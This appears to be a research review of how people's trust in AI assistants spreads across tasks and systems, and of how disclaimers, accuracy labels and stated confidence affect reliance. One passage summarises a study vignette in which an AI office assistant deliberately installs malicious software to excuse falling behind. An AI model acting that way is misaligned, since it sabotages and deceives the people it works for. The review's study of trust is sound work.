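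Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) review this work in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* and note two differences between the studies. Those that found system-wide distrust often put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which leaves little attention for judging each component separately. Only three studies ran over several days, and all three were among the few that found component-specific trust. Nobody has tested either explanation properly, but both suggest that someone who has used an assistant for a year, at her own pace, would be better than most laboratory participants at limiting her distrust to the component that failed.

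Lopez and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to testing a single assistant with several jobs. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different voice for each room. The lights in every room worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. In the next 48 rounds, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time.

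| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living-room lights (0–100) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms' lights | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Living-room tasks given to an assistant | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Other tasks given to an assistant | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

Among students who heard one voice, trust in the assistant in the other rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a change in one room coincided with changes in the others, but trust in those other rooms rose rather than fell, so distrust didn't spread. The kitchen lights may have looked better by comparison with the living room's. Trust may also have risen because students handed over only about a third of the tasks at first, so they had seen the assistant succeed about four times per room when they first rated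 it, and many more times by the end. That doesn't explain why students who heard four voices, and also saw a perfect record in those rooms, didn't trust the assistants there more. The number of voices made no reliable difference to how much students used the assistants.

This conflicts with Muir and Moray's result, and I wouldn't pick a winner from two experiments this different.

 

The smart-home assistant also announced each failure aloud, which made its weak spot obvious. A chatbot usually sounds the same whether its building estimate is good or bad.

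### When one algorithm's mistake counts against another

Distrust can also spread between unrelated systems. In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise a person's failure to other people.

In one of these studies, 502 people first read that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations in the United States are inaccurate. They then read that Michigan had used either an algorithm or a person to calculate these benefits, and that most of the results were wrong. They rated how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) calculating benefits for Arkansas would also get them wrong. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.4 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person.

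Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as outsiders and tend to think outsiders are all alike. Participants rated algorithms that do such work as more alike (5.6) than people who do it (4.5), and these ratings statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap between the two groups. Knowing more about AI, as measured by a 16-question test, made no difference. The effect also appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology.

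Other studies in the series changed the size of the effect:

- When participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common, the gap between algorithm and person shrank from 0.9 points to a statistically unreliable 0.2.
- When the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, people expected no more errors than from a person alone.
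- People who were uncomfortable with new technology generalised more from an algorithm's failure. Among the most comfortable, there was no reliable gap.

The studies had no group that read about no failure, so some of the gap could come from people already expecting government algorithms to make more mistakes. The contractor result is the best evidence against this, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after people learned that the algorithms differ. But that message came close to telling people not to generalise, so the result isn't surprising.

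If this explanation is right and people think algorithms are interchangeable, one algorithm's success should also raise their expectations of the others. Longoni and colleagues didn't test that, but the trivia quiz suggests that people expect an AI that is good or bad at one task to be similarly good or bad at others.

A different explanation would apply only to failures. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found in four experiments that people generalise AI errors more broadly than human ones, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. A person may learn from an error, which makes it a weaker guide to how they will do next time. A success needs no correcting, so believing that AI can't learn would give people more reason to generalise from its failures but not from its successes.

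### One bad apple

In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment to test whether watching one algorithm perform badly makes people less willing to use unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues report that it did, partly because they lost confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. *One Bad Apple* is a short conference paper, so its result is better treated as promising than as established.

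Bad behaviour, like bad performance, may spread. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about an office assistant, either human or AI, that deliberately installed either malicious software, as an excuse for falling behind, or ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, would be to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among those who read about the malicious software.

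| Assistant and its group | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot; chatbot assistants (study 1) | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Human; personal assistants (study 1) | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| AI called Ezal; AIs in general (study 2) | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Human called Ezal; humans in general (study 2) | 2.9 | 0.1 |

In the first study, which had about 720 participants, the two groups' rises didn't reliably differ. In the second, with 684, one bad AI damaged the reputation of AIs in general, while one bad human barely affected the reputation of humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as a more uniform group and have too little experience of them to hold firm views. The second explanation doesn't require bias, because everyone has met so many humans that one more dishonest human assistant should barely change their view of humans in general.

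Even after reading about the malicious AI, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally (3.6) than humans in general (about 4.1). The double standard therefore refers to how much opinions changed, not to the final ratings. The assistants behaved either badly or neutrally, so the experiments can't show whether a good deed would have affected opinions of the wider group as much.

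### Are people still harder on algorithms?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) describes the original five studies, in which participants watched forecasts of outcomes such as MBA students' success, then chose whether to rely on an algorithm or a human. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the human.

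One common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Suppose someone expects 90% accuracy from an algorithm and 70% from a person, and each expectation carries the weight of 8.3 earlier answers. By the updating rule from earlier sections, one error should lower her expectation of the algorithm by about 10 points, to 80%, and of the person by about 8 points, to 62%. High expectations can therefore explain a steeper fall in trust, but not a preference for the worse forecaster.

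By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation" in 2019, in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, although experts in the subject did this less. The two findings are compatible if people start out favouring algorithms and turn against them when they see errors.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed people for longer, having 87 participants forecast river levels over ten rounds. Participants received identical advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first piece of advice was so bad that anyone who followed it lost 30% of their tokens, but the rest was good. People didn't penalize the algorithm more than the expert after the bad start, and their use of the algorithm's advice grew faster afterwards. Over the whole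 experiment, they gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40 and the expert's 0.31. But the mistake came before the algorithm had built up a good record in the task.

An algorithm's errors may also seem worse when using algorithms is unusual. Tariq and colleagues told 594 people about a college that had tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm. In both versions, the one tested missed 16 of the 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. Some participants read that colleges normally use human officers, and others that they normally use algorithms. When humans were the norm, people judged the algorithm's errors more harshly than the officer's, by 5.0 to 4.2 on a six-point scale. When algorithms were the norm, the scores were 4.9 for the algorithm and 4.6 for the officer.

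The gap shrank by more than half, but mostly because people became harder on the human. They were hardly more forgiving of the algorithm. If the same thing happens as AI becomes normal in real workplaces, AI will compare more favorably with people, but its mistakes may reduce trust in it nearly as much as before. However, an invented convention is a weak substitute for years of experience with the technology.

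These experiments also measure how people react to an advisor's errors in the task where it made them. They help explain why a failure might cause a large loss of trust, but not how far that loss spreads to other subjects.

### Is distrust the larger spillover?

A single failure should spread more than a single success, because an error surprises the programmer more. Suppose she starts out expecting 80% accuracy on both code and building, gives that expectation as much weight as 8.3 observed answers, and thinks the correlation between the two abilities (ρ) is 0.5. If assistants' accuracy varies equally in both domains, one wrong answer about code should lower her expectation for building by about 4 points, while one right answer should raise it by about 1.

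But a good assistant gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so trust spreads further over a year even though a single failure can spread further than a single success. If the assistant gets 95 of its first 100 coding answers right, her expectation of its building advice should end up about 7 points higher than it started, although each error moved it several times as much as a right answer would have at the same point.

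A study would have to find a gap larger than this to show that people overreact to failure. Most of the studies above can't, because they include no success to compare with the failure. The few that include both give mixed evidence. In Koenig and Jaswal's study, young children carried over distrust but not trust, though the samples were tiny and the distrust may have stayed within one subject area. Vafa and colleagues estimated that, for random pairs of questions, wrong answers were only somewhat more likely than right ones to change people's expectations.

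Biswas and colleagues point out that earlier spillover studies typically involve different systems or imaginary scenarios, whereas theirs follows one AI through several tasks. Their data could also be used to test whether failure lowers expectations more than success raises them. About 80 of their participants planned trips before seeing the AI do any other task, about 40 did so after seeing only its success with pictures, and about 40 after seeing only its failure with grammar. The first group's starting expectations would be the baseline for both changes. The comparison would need to account for the AI's accuracy on the two earlier tasks, since the 30% in the failed task is probably further from what people expect than the 90% in the successful one.

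Distrust may also last longer once it has spread, because someone who stops using an assistant sees no more answers that could change her mind. This happened to the parents who gave up on a useful chatbot after two strange answers. Someone who keeps using an assistant can correct her opinion as she sees more answers, at least where she can check them. The programmer is fairly safe from lasting distrust, because a year of working code is stronger evidence about the assistant's coding than a bad building estimate. Her neighbour has no such record. If his first question is about builders and the answer is poor, he may never find out that the assistant can program.

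## Does telling people where an AI is weak help?

The programmer may trust her assistant too much on building, and her neighbour may trust it too little on code, because neither knows how accurate it is on that subject. The obvious remedy is to tell them. A notice beside the assistant's answers could state only that AI makes mistakes, give one overall accuracy figure, give separate figures for code and building, or describe the questions the assistant tends to get wrong, such as how long a particular team of builders will take.

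A useful notice would make the programmer rely less on the assistant for building but no less for software. This table uses invented weights to show the difference. The error sizes are the same as before, so the best weights are 0.8 for software and 0.2 for building.

| Notice (invented figures) | Weight, software | Weight, building | Squared error, software | Squared error, building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
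| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 31 | 125 |
| "AI can make mistakes" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 51 | 85 |
| One high overall figure | 0.6 | 0.6 | 25 | 160 |
| Separate figures for each domain | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21 | 85 |

The general warning and the separate figures improve her building estimates by the same amount, but the warning makes her software estimates much worse. If she asks about both subjects equally often, the warning still cuts her average error from 78 to 68, which is about the lowest possible with a single weight for both subjects. If nine in ten of her questions are about software, the warning raises her average error from 41 to 55.

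Most experiments cover only one domain, so they can't show whether a notice works selectively in this sense. Instead, they compare how people respond to right and wrong advice. Someone who learns that an assistant is right about building only 60% of the time should follow less of its building advice, including advice that happens to be right, because she can't tell from that figure which answers are wrong. A model's own statements of confidence might help her tell. In a study confined to building questions, her sensible response to the figure would look like a general loss of trust.

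### Does "AI can make mistakes" change anything?

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to be ambiguous between two diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Some students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

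The title slightly overstates what the data show. The students took so little advice that a warning could hardly have reduced it, and the margin of error runs from roughly half as much switching with the warning as without it to twice as much. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial also can't show whether the warning would have affected the following of right and wrong advice differently.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did separate the two. They recruited 400 people and gave each two logic questions from a law school admission test and two pictures of objects to count, such as jellybeans. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad answers were about equally common. For a quarter of participants, every piece of advice ended with the same one-sentence reminder to verify the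 information because the model might not know the full context.

| Advice | Followed without disclaimer | Followed with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, right | 66% | 71% |
| Logic, wrong | 56% | 44% |
| Counting, better than own estimate | 80% | 74% |
| Counting, no better than own estimate | 61% | 53% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have had the desired effect, although only the drop in following wrong advice came close to statistical reliability (p = 0.05). The ratio of good to bad reliance also improved (p = 0.04), but that was one of nine comparisons the researchers made on the logic questions. On the counting task, where "followed" means moving more than halfway to the advice, people followed good and bad advice less by about the same amount, and neither change was statistically reliable by that measure.

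So the same disclaimer may have been selective on one task and not on the other. It isn't clear why a fixed disclaimer would help people recognise wrong logic. Perhaps it prompted them to reread the argument and check it for themselves, which they couldn't do with a count of 800 jellybeans. If that is right, a general warning would help the programmer more with code than with building. The participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade as people get used to it.

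Longer warnings can lower people's trust in AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean they rely on it less. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with cards that explained particular risks of language models. Some of their 500 participants saw cards about health and others saw general ones. The cards lowered trust in language models for health information by nearly half a standard deviation, and the health cards lowered it more than the general ones. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model, which was the other aim.

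The cards' effects varied by task. They changed people's preference between a language model and an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with conditions such as arthritis, but people still preferred the model for emotional companionship. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how good the models were at each task or whether anyone followed bad advice, so we can't tell whether the cards lowered trust where the models were weak. People who saw the cards also rated the importance of each risk, which the comparison group didn't do, so some of the effect may come from spending several minutes thinking about what could go wrong.

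Lowering people's trust in an AI may not change their behaviour much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to false statements by AI. In one experiment it describes, by Spearing and others, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest methods to introduce, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed.

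### What do users see now?

Chatbots commonly carry a one-line warning of this kind. The ChatGPT warning that Kıyak and colleagues used, for example, doesn't indicate which information most needs checking. Someone who has run hundreds of the assistant's programs already knows that it can make mistakes, but not whether it makes more of them about plaster than about programming.

Warnings about particular subjects may have become rarer. O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that companies have dropped medical disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in the article, suggests that this might be one way companies are trying to win more trust as they compete for users. A medical disclaimer is a crude domain label because it gives no accuracy figure and covers all medical questions, from sunburn to surgery. But it still warns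 people not to skip the doctor just because the AI answered questions on other subjects well.

Developers can publish more detail in model cards, which are documents describing a model's uses and limits. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations. That figure covers developers of every size, so it is weak evidence about the leading companies. A user planning an extension is also unlikely to read a model card.

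Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also promotes its system, often as reliable, and that this promotion can suppress the doubts the disclaimer is meant to raise.

### Why one accuracy figure could feed spillover

A single accuracy figure is more informative than a warning, and people respond to it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether people still respond to the figure after seeing how the model performs. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others had read no figure. Everyone saw the same answers from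 the model.

After 20 predictions, people saw a screen showing their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%, and then made 20 more. The accuracy originally stated for the model explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to its answer before they saw the screen, and 1.4% afterwards. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

Some of that remaining influence is sensible, since 20 predictions are a small sample. A model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer of them right about 13% of the time. But a model that is 95% accurate will do that badly less than 2% of the time, so people who were told 95% had good reason to stop believing that figure.

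A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The stated accuracy still mattered after people had seen the model get everything right, but had no detectable effect after they had seen it get only 55% right. A third, with 1,042 people, compared 50% and 90%, and this wider gap mattered even when the model had been right 55% of the time. The accuracy people observed mattered whichever figure they had read. Seeing how a model performs therefore weakens the effect of its stated accuracy but doesn't always remove it.

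High figures also seem to have had more effect than low ones. Before the feedback, people who had read 90% or 95% followed the model more than the rest, but those who had read 60% or 70% generally didn't differ reliably from those who had read no figure. Marking a weak domain with a low number may therefore do little to reduce reliance on the AI there. However, the participants may not have expected much of a speed-dating model, and a low figure could have more effect on people who expect a lot from today's assistants.

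Yin and colleagues used only one task, so they didn't test spillover. But their results suggest how even an accurate overall figure could cause it. Suppose a developer tests the programmer's assistant on nine coding questions for every building question. If it gets 95% of the coding questions and 60% of the building questions right, it scores 91.5% overall. For coding, the programmer can check that figure against a year of running the assistant's code. She rarely finds out whether its answers about building were right, so she has little reason to doubt the figure there, even though it is more than 30 points too high.

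### Describing the cases an AI gets wrong

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) comes closest to testing selective labels. In its experiment, 225 people each spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI they were told was 90% accurate, and some had the same AI with notes on its weak spots.

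The AI's answers were scripted. Each person saw 30 items, of which 20 were ordinary, and the AI got 19 of those right. The other ten came from two groups of five where the AI was weak, and it got two right in one group and one in the other. The weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks in the fake review task, and two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker in the bird task. With each of these items, people in the third condition saw a note that the AI was, for example, only 20% accurate for this type of item, or that it confused these two birds 80% of the time.

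The notes reliably helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups. People who had the AI without the notes identified the woodpeckers less accurately than people who had no AI. Adding the notes reliably improved accuracy, undoing harm that the AI had caused. In the satellite task, people were about 90% accurate by themselves and could already see when the AI was wrong.

The fake reviews are harder to explain. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do with the information. But each review was either real or fake, so if an AI is right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. People working alone got 56% of the reviews right, so anyone who believed the note could have done much better by reversing the AI's answers. Apparently few did. An accuracy figure may need to come with an instruction, such as "choose the other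 answer".

Cabrera and colleagues found a more consistent benefit on the 20 ordinary items, where they report that people relied on the AI more when they had notes on where it was weak. That would be the opposite of a general loss of trust. On ordinary reviews, people with the notes were about 21 points more accurate than people without AI, compared with about 14 points for people who had the AI but no notes. But with about 25 people per group, the differences between AI users with and without the notes were not statistically reliable on the ordinary items, or in overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

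This study shows that, at least for woodpeckers, a specific note can prevent people from over-relying on an AI where it is weak, without obvious harm elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as better error-checking and reliance across all three tasks. The notes did not reliably change how much people said they trusted the AI, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect on reliance.

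### Would a label for each domain work?

In principle, a domain label could remove nearly all of the spillover. In the earlier example, the programmer starts out expecting 82.5% accuracy on building and her neighbour expects 70%, each with the weight of 8.3 answers. They then read on a label that the assistant got 60 of 100 building questions right. If they give those results the same weight as answers they have checked themselves, she should expect 62% and he should expect 61%.

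People may not give a label that much weight. If the programmer treats it as equivalent to only five answers of her own, she will still expect the assistant to be right 74% of the time. She gets 70% right alone, so she will keep siding with the assistant whenever they disagree, and the label will change her opinion of it but not her decisions. The label would have to count for at least 11 answers to make her trust herself instead.

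Nobody seems to have tested this with a general-purpose assistant. Biswas and colleagues propose reliability indicators for each domain, accuracy dashboards, and running histories that might show that 8 of 10 factual answers in a session had been verified. They also suggest making different kinds of task look more distinct on the screen. These ideas are reasonable, but their experiment included none of them. The smart-home study gives little support to the last one, because a separate voice for each room made no reliable difference to use.

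Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content, so even the basic claim that people check answers more carefully in subjects they know to be risky is still an assumption.

Researchers could use Biswas and colleagues' three tasks to test whether accuracy labels limit spillover. Some participants would see the AI succeed with pictures before getting its grammar advice, and others would start with grammar. Half of each group would see a label giving the AI's accuracy on the current task. If labels limit spillover, the two groups' reliance on the grammar advice should differ less among people who saw the label. Reliance on the picture answers should stay high. Participants would also need to see the advice before deciding, so that the researchers could count how often they followed right and wrong answers.

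### Why labels are hard to get right

A label also has to fit the question. The programmer's request for a building schedule involves construction, arithmetic and some knowledge of local builders. If she asks the assistant to write a program that calculates the schedule, it also involves coding. Cabrera and colleagues had already sorted every item in their experiment into its group. A chatbot would have to sort questions itself, and it could put a question about builders under "planning" or "maths" and show a reassuring number.

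Narrower domains would help, but every domain label is still an average, so it has the same problem as the overall figure on a smaller scale. An assistant that is right 90% of the time about building regulations and 30% of the time about schedules could be labeled 60% accurate on "building", if the test had equal numbers of each. That label would make the programmer too cautious about regulations and too trusting about schedules.

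Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also turn to language models for life choices and ethical judgments, where there is no clear standard for a correct answer. A developer could still warn people about such uses, but couldn't honestly report an accuracy rate for them.

Users may not notice the label. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of short pieces of advice. The average was between 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 for advice with a disclaimer, depending on where it appeared, and 3.1 for advice without one. The survey is small, but people who report being influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there probably don't read disclaimers closely. Cabrera and colleagues showed their notes on only a third of the items, partly because people tend to ignore messages that appear all the time.

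Labels also go out of date. Two recent models with the same maths score differed by 20 points on vision, so a developer can't assume that a new model has the old one's weaknesses. Cabrera and colleagues see this as a reason to have labels, because users could see at once from an updated label what had changed. That works only if someone repeats the tests for every domain and version.

An outdated label can do harm whether it is too high or too low, but researchers would be more likely to miss one that is too low. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of reliance concentrate on over-reliance, somewhat neglect people who ignore good advice, and seldom follow users while a system's performance changes. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises its accuracy on yes-or-no building questions from 60% to 85%, but the label still says 60%. The programmer, who gets 70% right alone, would follow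 the label and trust her own judgment. Over 100 questions, she would get 15 fewer right than if she had taken the assistant's answers.

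## Can an AI's own statements of confidence limit over-reliance?

A label can only describe the assistant's answers about building on average. If the assistant also stated how sure it was of each answer, the programmer would have evidence about the specific question she asked. Similarly, in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, a very wide range of dates could reveal that a human advisor knew little.

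Suppose the assistant answers 100 yes-or-no building questions and gets 60 right. It reports 90% confidence in 25 answers and 50% in the other 75, and both figures are accurate. The programmer, working alone, gets 70% right in both groups. If she follows the assistant only when it reports 90% confidence, she will get 75 right on average. A label giving only its 60% accuracy across the whole domain would lead her to rely on her own answers, and she would average 70. Her opinion of the assistant's code wouldn't affect these results as long as she believed the figures.

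### Right on average, wrong about building

A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it says 90%, 60% of the time when it says 60%, and so on. Its calibration gap in a domain is

$$\text{gap} = \text{average stated confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

A positive gap means the model is overconfident. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence in every answer, but is right 90% of the time about code and 60% of the time about building. Its gap is zero for code and 30 points for building. If 90% of a tester's questions are about code, the overall gap is only 3 points, and the assistant looks well calibrated. The programmer will follow all its building answers because 90% is better than she can do, and she will get 60% of them right instead of 70%.

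As with a single accuracy figure, her experience with code would give her good reason to believe the 90%. So spillover can still occur when the assistant displays its confidence, but the trust she carries over is in the assistant's figures.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It can hide poor calibration in weaker domains unless researchers calculate it separately for each domain.

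Besides being well calibrated, an assistant has to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If it said 60% with every building answer, it would have no calibration gap, but she would learn no more from its confidence than from a label. Researchers measure this second property by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

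### Do people act on a confidence figure?

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000. Participants made a prediction, then chose between their own answer and a statistical model's. Half of them saw accurate figures for how often the model was right about similar individuals, such as 8 times out of 10.

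People who saw the model's confidence figures chose the model more often when its confidence was at least 80%, while people who didn't see them chose it about equally often whatever its confidence. The figures had the same effect on participants who had to decide before seeing the model's answer, so people were responding to the confidence itself.

But their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. In the building example, suppose the programmer gets 85% right when the assistant is confident and 65% when it isn't, which is still 70% overall. Then, if she follows it only when it is confident, she gets 71 answers right instead of 75.

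In the experiment, participants were right 65% of the time alone and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. So anyone going by the confidence figure alone would have done best to follow the model every time. Over-reliance is a bigger danger where the person is better than the AI, as the programmer is on building, and the experiment didn't test that.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

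A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and everyone could look things up. For some, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

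| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |

First-person hedges reliably reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People without AI were most accurate (74%), which isn't surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

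Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges still helped, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. A search reduces accuracy little if the AI was right, and can correct the answer if it was wrong.

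The same hedges made people less willing to use the system again, which gives a developer a reason to leave them out.

### What people miss in an AI's explanation

Most chatbot users see no confidence figure and have to judge the model's confidence from the answer's wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, the study mentioned earlier in which people generally overestimated language models' accuracy, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much users miss when they rely on wording.

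The 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which participants couldn't see. Some read ordinary explanations, and others read versions that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The table shows how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one.

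| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, people were only a little better than chance at judging the model's answers. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better on it. The programmer therefore can't rely on knowing a bit about building to notice when the assistant is guessing.

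Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that people's accuracy was 49.8% after they saw an AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation, although their confidence had gone up. An assistant's advice about plaster may therefore gain trust just by being long.

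The last column of the table is less certain than the rest because nobody in the study used an assistant whose wording followed its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed people the different wordings regardless of confidence, then kept only the trials in which wording and confidence happened to match, with cut-offs chosen to give good results. Matched wording also didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

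### The AI's confidence can become the user's

In the experiments so far, people used a confidence signal to judge the AI, but it may also change how they judge themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes from census data in three rounds of 40. They worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, they saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80%.

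People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's in the second round. In the third, after the AI was removed, it was still closer to the AI's than it had been in the first. Their accuracy remained at about 64%. Most people started out overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first round, but accuracy and confidence were not detectably related in later rounds.

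All the participants saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from practice. Feedback on each answer weakened the effect, which suggests that people adopt the AI's confidence more when they can't check the answers.

The results suggest that this reduces over-reliance. Among people who used the AI as an advisor, those with worse calibration followed less of its advice, both wrong and right, and were less accurate overall. Li and colleagues attribute this to people feeling surer of themselves and so sticking to their own answers. These are only correlations, in one task. If the effect carried over to another domain, a year with a confident coding assistant might make the programmer too sure of her own building estimates.

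After seeing the advice, people's confidence in their final answers followed the AI's confidence even more closely. On average it was within 3 points of the AI's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. So if the assistant wrongly says it is 90% sure about the builders, the programmer may end up nearly as sure.

### Are language models more overconfident where they are weak?

The census models were simple classifiers with accurate confidence figures. Producing such figures is harder for language models, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

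*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged only 59%, but underconfident on the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions.

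People show the same pattern. A simple explanation is that confidence falls by less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so overconfidence grows. To measure this, Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models also estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers compared these estimates with the true probabilities from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the true figure was about 10%.

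For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in ordinary chat models but by less than 2 in models trained to reason before answering. Suppose the programmer's assistant is 90% accurate on code and perfectly calibrated there, but only 60% accurate on building. At those rates, a chat model would report 82% confidence on building and a reasoning model 65%. She gets 70% right on her own, so the chat model's stated confidence would lead her to follow it when she should trust her own judgment, while the reasoning model's would not.

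A reasoning model may do less well on real building questions. A one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year range, but a question about a building schedule may not show how much information is missing.

More recent models range from very well to very badly calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which included mental puzzles about moving objects and questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, was severely overconfident on the object puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing every answer and stating 25% confidence, the true odds with four options. The benchmark compares kinds of uncertainty, not subjects such as law and building,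 so it shows only that calibration can vary a lot between tasks.

Overconfidence is most extreme when weak models answer hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports models that answered 16% to 29% of a set of academic questions correctly, with stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Overconfidence can vary with language as well as subject. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

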